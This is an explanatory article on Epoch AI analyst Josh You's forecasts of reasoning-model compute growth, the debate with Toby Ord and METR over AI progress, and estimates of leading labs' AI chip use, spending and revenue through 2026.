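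Some press coverage lost these distinctions. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) changed his "may" to "will" in the headline, although it quotes his original sentence further down. It also begins by forecasting slower "advancements" within a year, whereas Josh You had applied that date to the growth of compute and said slower progress might follow. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* was more careful and used the fourfold figure only for compute.

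### The dispute with Toby Ord

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, questioned how much of reasoning models' improvement came from the training itself. A company pays for training once, but it pays for a reasoning model's long chains of reasoning on every query. If most of the improvement comes from longer reasoning, more training won't help much unless the company also spends more on each answer.

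Ord's first evidence came from data that Anson Ho and Arden Berg analysed in an Epoch AI article. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. Claude 3.7 can answer with or without extended thinking. Ho and Berg attributed the improvement that remained with thinking off to training and the rest to longer reasoning, and found that each accounted for roughly half. However, even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5.

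Ord therefore compared the two models at equal length. On a set of high-school competition problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer reasoning added 28. They added 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and 4 and 45 points on a mock version of AIME.

According to Ord, Josh You replied that the increase in reasoning length was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling up reinforcement learning. Ord responded in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* using OpenAI's charts. They show o1's AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning, which is half as steep. Ord calculated that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more compute. He argued that companies had been able to afford such increases only because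 they started from almost nothing, and that they would soon find further increases impractical.

Josh You and Ord expected the cheap growth to end for the same reason, but Ord was much more pessimistic about the returns to training beyond that point.

In February 2026, a colleague of Josh You's responded to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, and You commented on the draft. The colleague agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but pointed out that Ord had read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers along the compute axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method more than doubled the slope.

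The cost of longer reasoning also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for a similar score, at about a third of the cost.

Ord's comparison of the two Claude models is good evidence about the first round of reasoning training, at least for one company. It doesn't cover later rounds, so it can't settle what Josh You said about them. The 10,000-fold estimate does cover them, but it is based on much less data.

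### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

At least one company seems to have reached the limit sooner than You's middle estimate. In July 2025, two months after his article, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In October, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

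Later figures for those companies are still private, but the old growth rate could not have lasted. From 6 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, tenfold growth every four months would have brought reasoning compute to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by December 2026. That is nearly 40 times the compute of the largest training run if the fourfold trend held. In a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026, Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The world's chip supply limits how much faster any lab could expand.

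Progress in capabilities did not visibly slow. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 a year later. Any slowdown by then was too small to show in scores that are uncertain by about three points either way.

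His doubts about other fields have held up better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, but all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no change in pace.

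Some forecasters still expected a slowdown later in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time for this length at about 3.5 months and sketched a return to the older doubling time of seven months by the end of the year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

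The strongest evidence against a slowdown is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which researchers with access to internal data estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, and 1.4 times when models from all developers were included.

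This counts against You's suggestion that progress might slow, but it doesn't contradict his claim that compute growth must slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and training compute, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Both can be true if better methods made up for slower growth in compute, which Josh You had said was possible. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. Cotra (2026) treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She estimates that methods must have been improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double through better methods alone.

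Tadepalli (2026) gives AI less of the credit in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more compute for their experiments. Once he counts that compute, AI's share falls below half. Josh You had left the cost of such experiments out of his own estimate for lack of data.

In November 2026, the forum writer nostalgebraist suggested another explanation for the acceleration METR measured, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic may have reached large-scale reasoning training later, in which case the acceleration would come from the same scale-up that Josh You expected to reach a limit. But OpenAI went through that scale-up first, and nostalgebraist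 finds that OpenAI's models have kept roughly the same faster pace ever since.

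## Who uses the world's AI compute, and how fast spending and revenue are growing

A lab's total compute limits how far it can scale reasoning training, and the lab also needs the same chips to serve its users. In 2026, Josh You published estimates of how much compute the leading labs have and how quickly their revenue is growing. Labs increasingly use this revenue to pay for their compute.

### Owning chips and using them

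AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 H100e. Real workloads run below these peak speeds.

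In April 2026, Josh You and Venkat Somala launched AI Chip Owners, a dataset showing which companies own the world's AI chips. In two data insights written with Luke Emberson, they estimated that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Hardware ownership is a poor guide to which labs use the most AI compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google owns far more than its AI lab uses. In September, Josh You introduced a second dataset, AI Chip Users, which estimates the compute each lab uses for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns it.

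### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed its own capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures to H100 equivalents (H100e), Josh You assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier, since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts. Epoch AI's model then divides the power among those chips, adding about 14% to each server's own consumption to cover other computing equipment.

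| Chip | Power per chip, with overhead | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 watts | 0.66 | 754 |

OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. That would be 0.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if it had installed only H100s, or 1.6 million if it had installed only GB200s. Nvidia was selling both, so the model gives about 1.36 million. OpenAI already had about 386,000 H100e, which brings the total to 1.74 million.

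The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI's gigawatt figures include. Josh You thinks they cover only computing equipment, as is usual in the industry. If they also cover cooling and other building loads, a possibility weighted at 10% in the model, the total falls to just over 1 million H100e. The model also accounts for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between Nvidia selling chips and those chips running.

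As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the hourly price of renting a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate based on power. The same method gave 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, about a third more than the power figures imply, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck. Neither estimate counts the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as 25%.

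### Five labs at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

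The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google owned roughly five million H100e and said that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, while some of the rest runs systems largely unrelated to DeepMind, such as video recommendation. Outsiders estimated that Meta's chips were split about evenly between recommendation systems and frontier AI in mid-2025, but the company then moved sharply towards frontier AI. The two uses are also hard to separate because modern recommendation systems use much the same technology as language models.

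The estimate for Anthropic has a different weakness. It starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how investors saw its rival. The mix of chips matters less. Raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the median estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Anthropic's reported cloud bill is harder to reconcile with the memo. The bill was $6.8 billion for 2025, 42% of OpenAI's, whereas Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts of power was 74% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's compute were proportional to its spending, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below the published range. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips were cheaper or that much of its capacity arrived late in the year. Amazon's main campus for Anthropic alone had about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere, which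 supports the higher estimate.

### Room to outgrow the industry

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute. The estimate allows for the time it takes to install new chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

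He also thought the five labs together probably used less than half. The September medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so this claim depends on the shorter delay. He did not try to break down the rest. Smaller AI developers probably used some of it, along with companies running open models, recommendation systems and image generators.

The leading labs could therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of what it produces. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total had tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Josh You supposed that two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and that both growth rates continue. After t years their share is:

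20% × (4/3)^t

If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute starts at 20%, the top of You's range, and grows by a third each year, it doubles after ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five. Starting from 15%, it would reach 80% about a year later than it would from 20%. If all five labs' combined share grew at the same rate from 38%, it would reach 80% in about two and a half years.

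In practice, the labs have to get that share from others. Much of the world's compute is committed under long contracts, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud bill for 2025, for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2.

### Why he expects a limit but no wall

Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry would have to quadruple its annual output. In 2025, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, while capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose about 70%. If chips keep improving at the rate those two figures imply, quadrupling would require spending to rise about 2.5-fold a year.

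Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $15 trillion in 2030. Josh You concluded that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

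Josh You argues that compute, the fastest-growing physical input to AI, cannot keep growing at its current pace without a very different economy. He did not predict that AI progress would stop if compute growth slowed. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips to the ones they have, and newer chips would be better. Researchers can also keep finding better methods and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

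Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects the two labs to pass half of the world's compute slightly sooner than in You's illustration, which has them doing so in early 2029. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in this August podcast interview that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for the two labs. If the world's total triples during the year, their combined share would rise from about 18% to 28%, almost exactly where You's illustration puts it after one year.

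Patel gives another reason why the labs would win the bidding. He said a megawatt of compute costs roughly $10–15 million and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, so it can outbid other buyers. He expects total capital spending to rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028. Unless spending far exceeds $2 trillion, it would be growing more slowly than in 2025, so the labs would gain compute largely by taking it from other users.

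In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), You's colleague Campbell Hutcheson used Anthropic as a test case and found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to AI labs' growth.

### Supply and spending since May

Josh You also examined whether a war could interrupt the supply of chips. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026), he judged that even a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centres, partly because the chipmaker TSMC spent less than 3% of its revenue on electricity. He thought the loss of investment from the Gulf states might matter more, but cautioned that he was not an expert on war or energy.

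In October, You and Isabel Juniewicz reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the sales figures.

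This rate is for new chips, whereas the threefold growth in You's illustration is for all chips in operation. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. Two labs that kept quadrupling their compute every year would then go from 20% to 80% of the world's total in about three years instead of five.

The supply of AI compute can still rise sharply from one quarter to the next. In November, Somala and You estimated that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's figure and more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

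H100e may also understate how much useful work new chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, another Epoch AI data insight from November, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

The labs' spending has kept growing rapidly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reported in November that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an annual rate, that is about a 90-fold increase in just over three years, or slightly more than fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year.

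Anthropic's compute probably grew less than its spending on compute in the latest quarter. About $5 billion of that quarter's spending went on short-term rentals, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, citing the company's securities filing). Compute costs were 58% of revenue for the quarter, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

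Anthropic's commitments are far larger. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If its spending kept quadrupling annually, it would spend that $451.6 billion by about autumn 2028, so either the growth will slow or Anthropic will have to sign many more deals.

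### Revenue

A run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, so a company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) added the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic so that customers switching between them would not distort the trend. The combined run rate roughly tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

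Most of the increase came from Anthropic, which went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July. OpenAI had just over $40 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by the middle of the year, as Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman had said it could in a February data insight for Epoch AI.

When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Epoch AI estimates that such sales made up about $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. Assuming the same proportion in 2026, excluding all of these sales would have left Anthropic's run rate at about $50 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's.

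The reported $65 billion agrees well with the accounts Anthropic later filed for its stock market listing. Revenue for July to September was $16,956 million, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. That is an average for the quarter, so it best describes mid-August, two weeks after the reported figure. Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion on October 31, and steady growth from $65 billion to $81 billion would have reached about $67 billion in mid-August. Second-quarter revenue of $11,555 million, or $46 billion at an annual rate, also fits with what the press reported in May, when Anthropic was said to be approaching $45 billion.

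You and Bye offer two explanations for the growth. First, it may come from new capabilities. Coding agents seem to have become good enough to sell widely in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, much as ChatGPT had opened a new market three years earlier. If each such advance attracts new customers, revenue can keep rising quickly for as long as the models improve. Second, the growth may come from adoption spreading through the economy, which normally slows after a few years as a market fills up. They think both have contributed, but they have no measurement that separates the two.

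You and Bye also calculate what would happen if revenue kept tripling every year for six years. Revenue would grow to 729 times its starting level (3⁶), taking the two labs from $105 billion to $77 trillion and the whole generative AI market, which they put at nearly $200 billion, to almost $146 trillion. The world economy is a little over $100 trillion. They call the calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast, but use it to show that within about six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

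Growth had already begun to slow. You and Bye noted that the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and took about four months to double again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 47%, after 144% in the previous quarter. Its run rate rose about 25% between the end of July and the end of October, or about 2.4-fold a year. That is still very fast for a company of its size, but it is below the threefold rate in the six-year calculation. Growth was also uneven. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes a surge in October alone and a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply.

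### Adoption and chatbot use

Revenue doesn't measure how many people use AI or what they use it for. None of You's ten most recent publications for Epoch AI measures adoption or chatbot use directly, and mainly his colleagues do that work. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, Tara Abrishami reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Emberson and Edelman found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

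According to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, a database credited to the whole team, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by August 2025 and handled more than 3 billion messages a day. That daily message count was three times the one Josh You had used six months earlier to estimate ChatGPT's total energy use.
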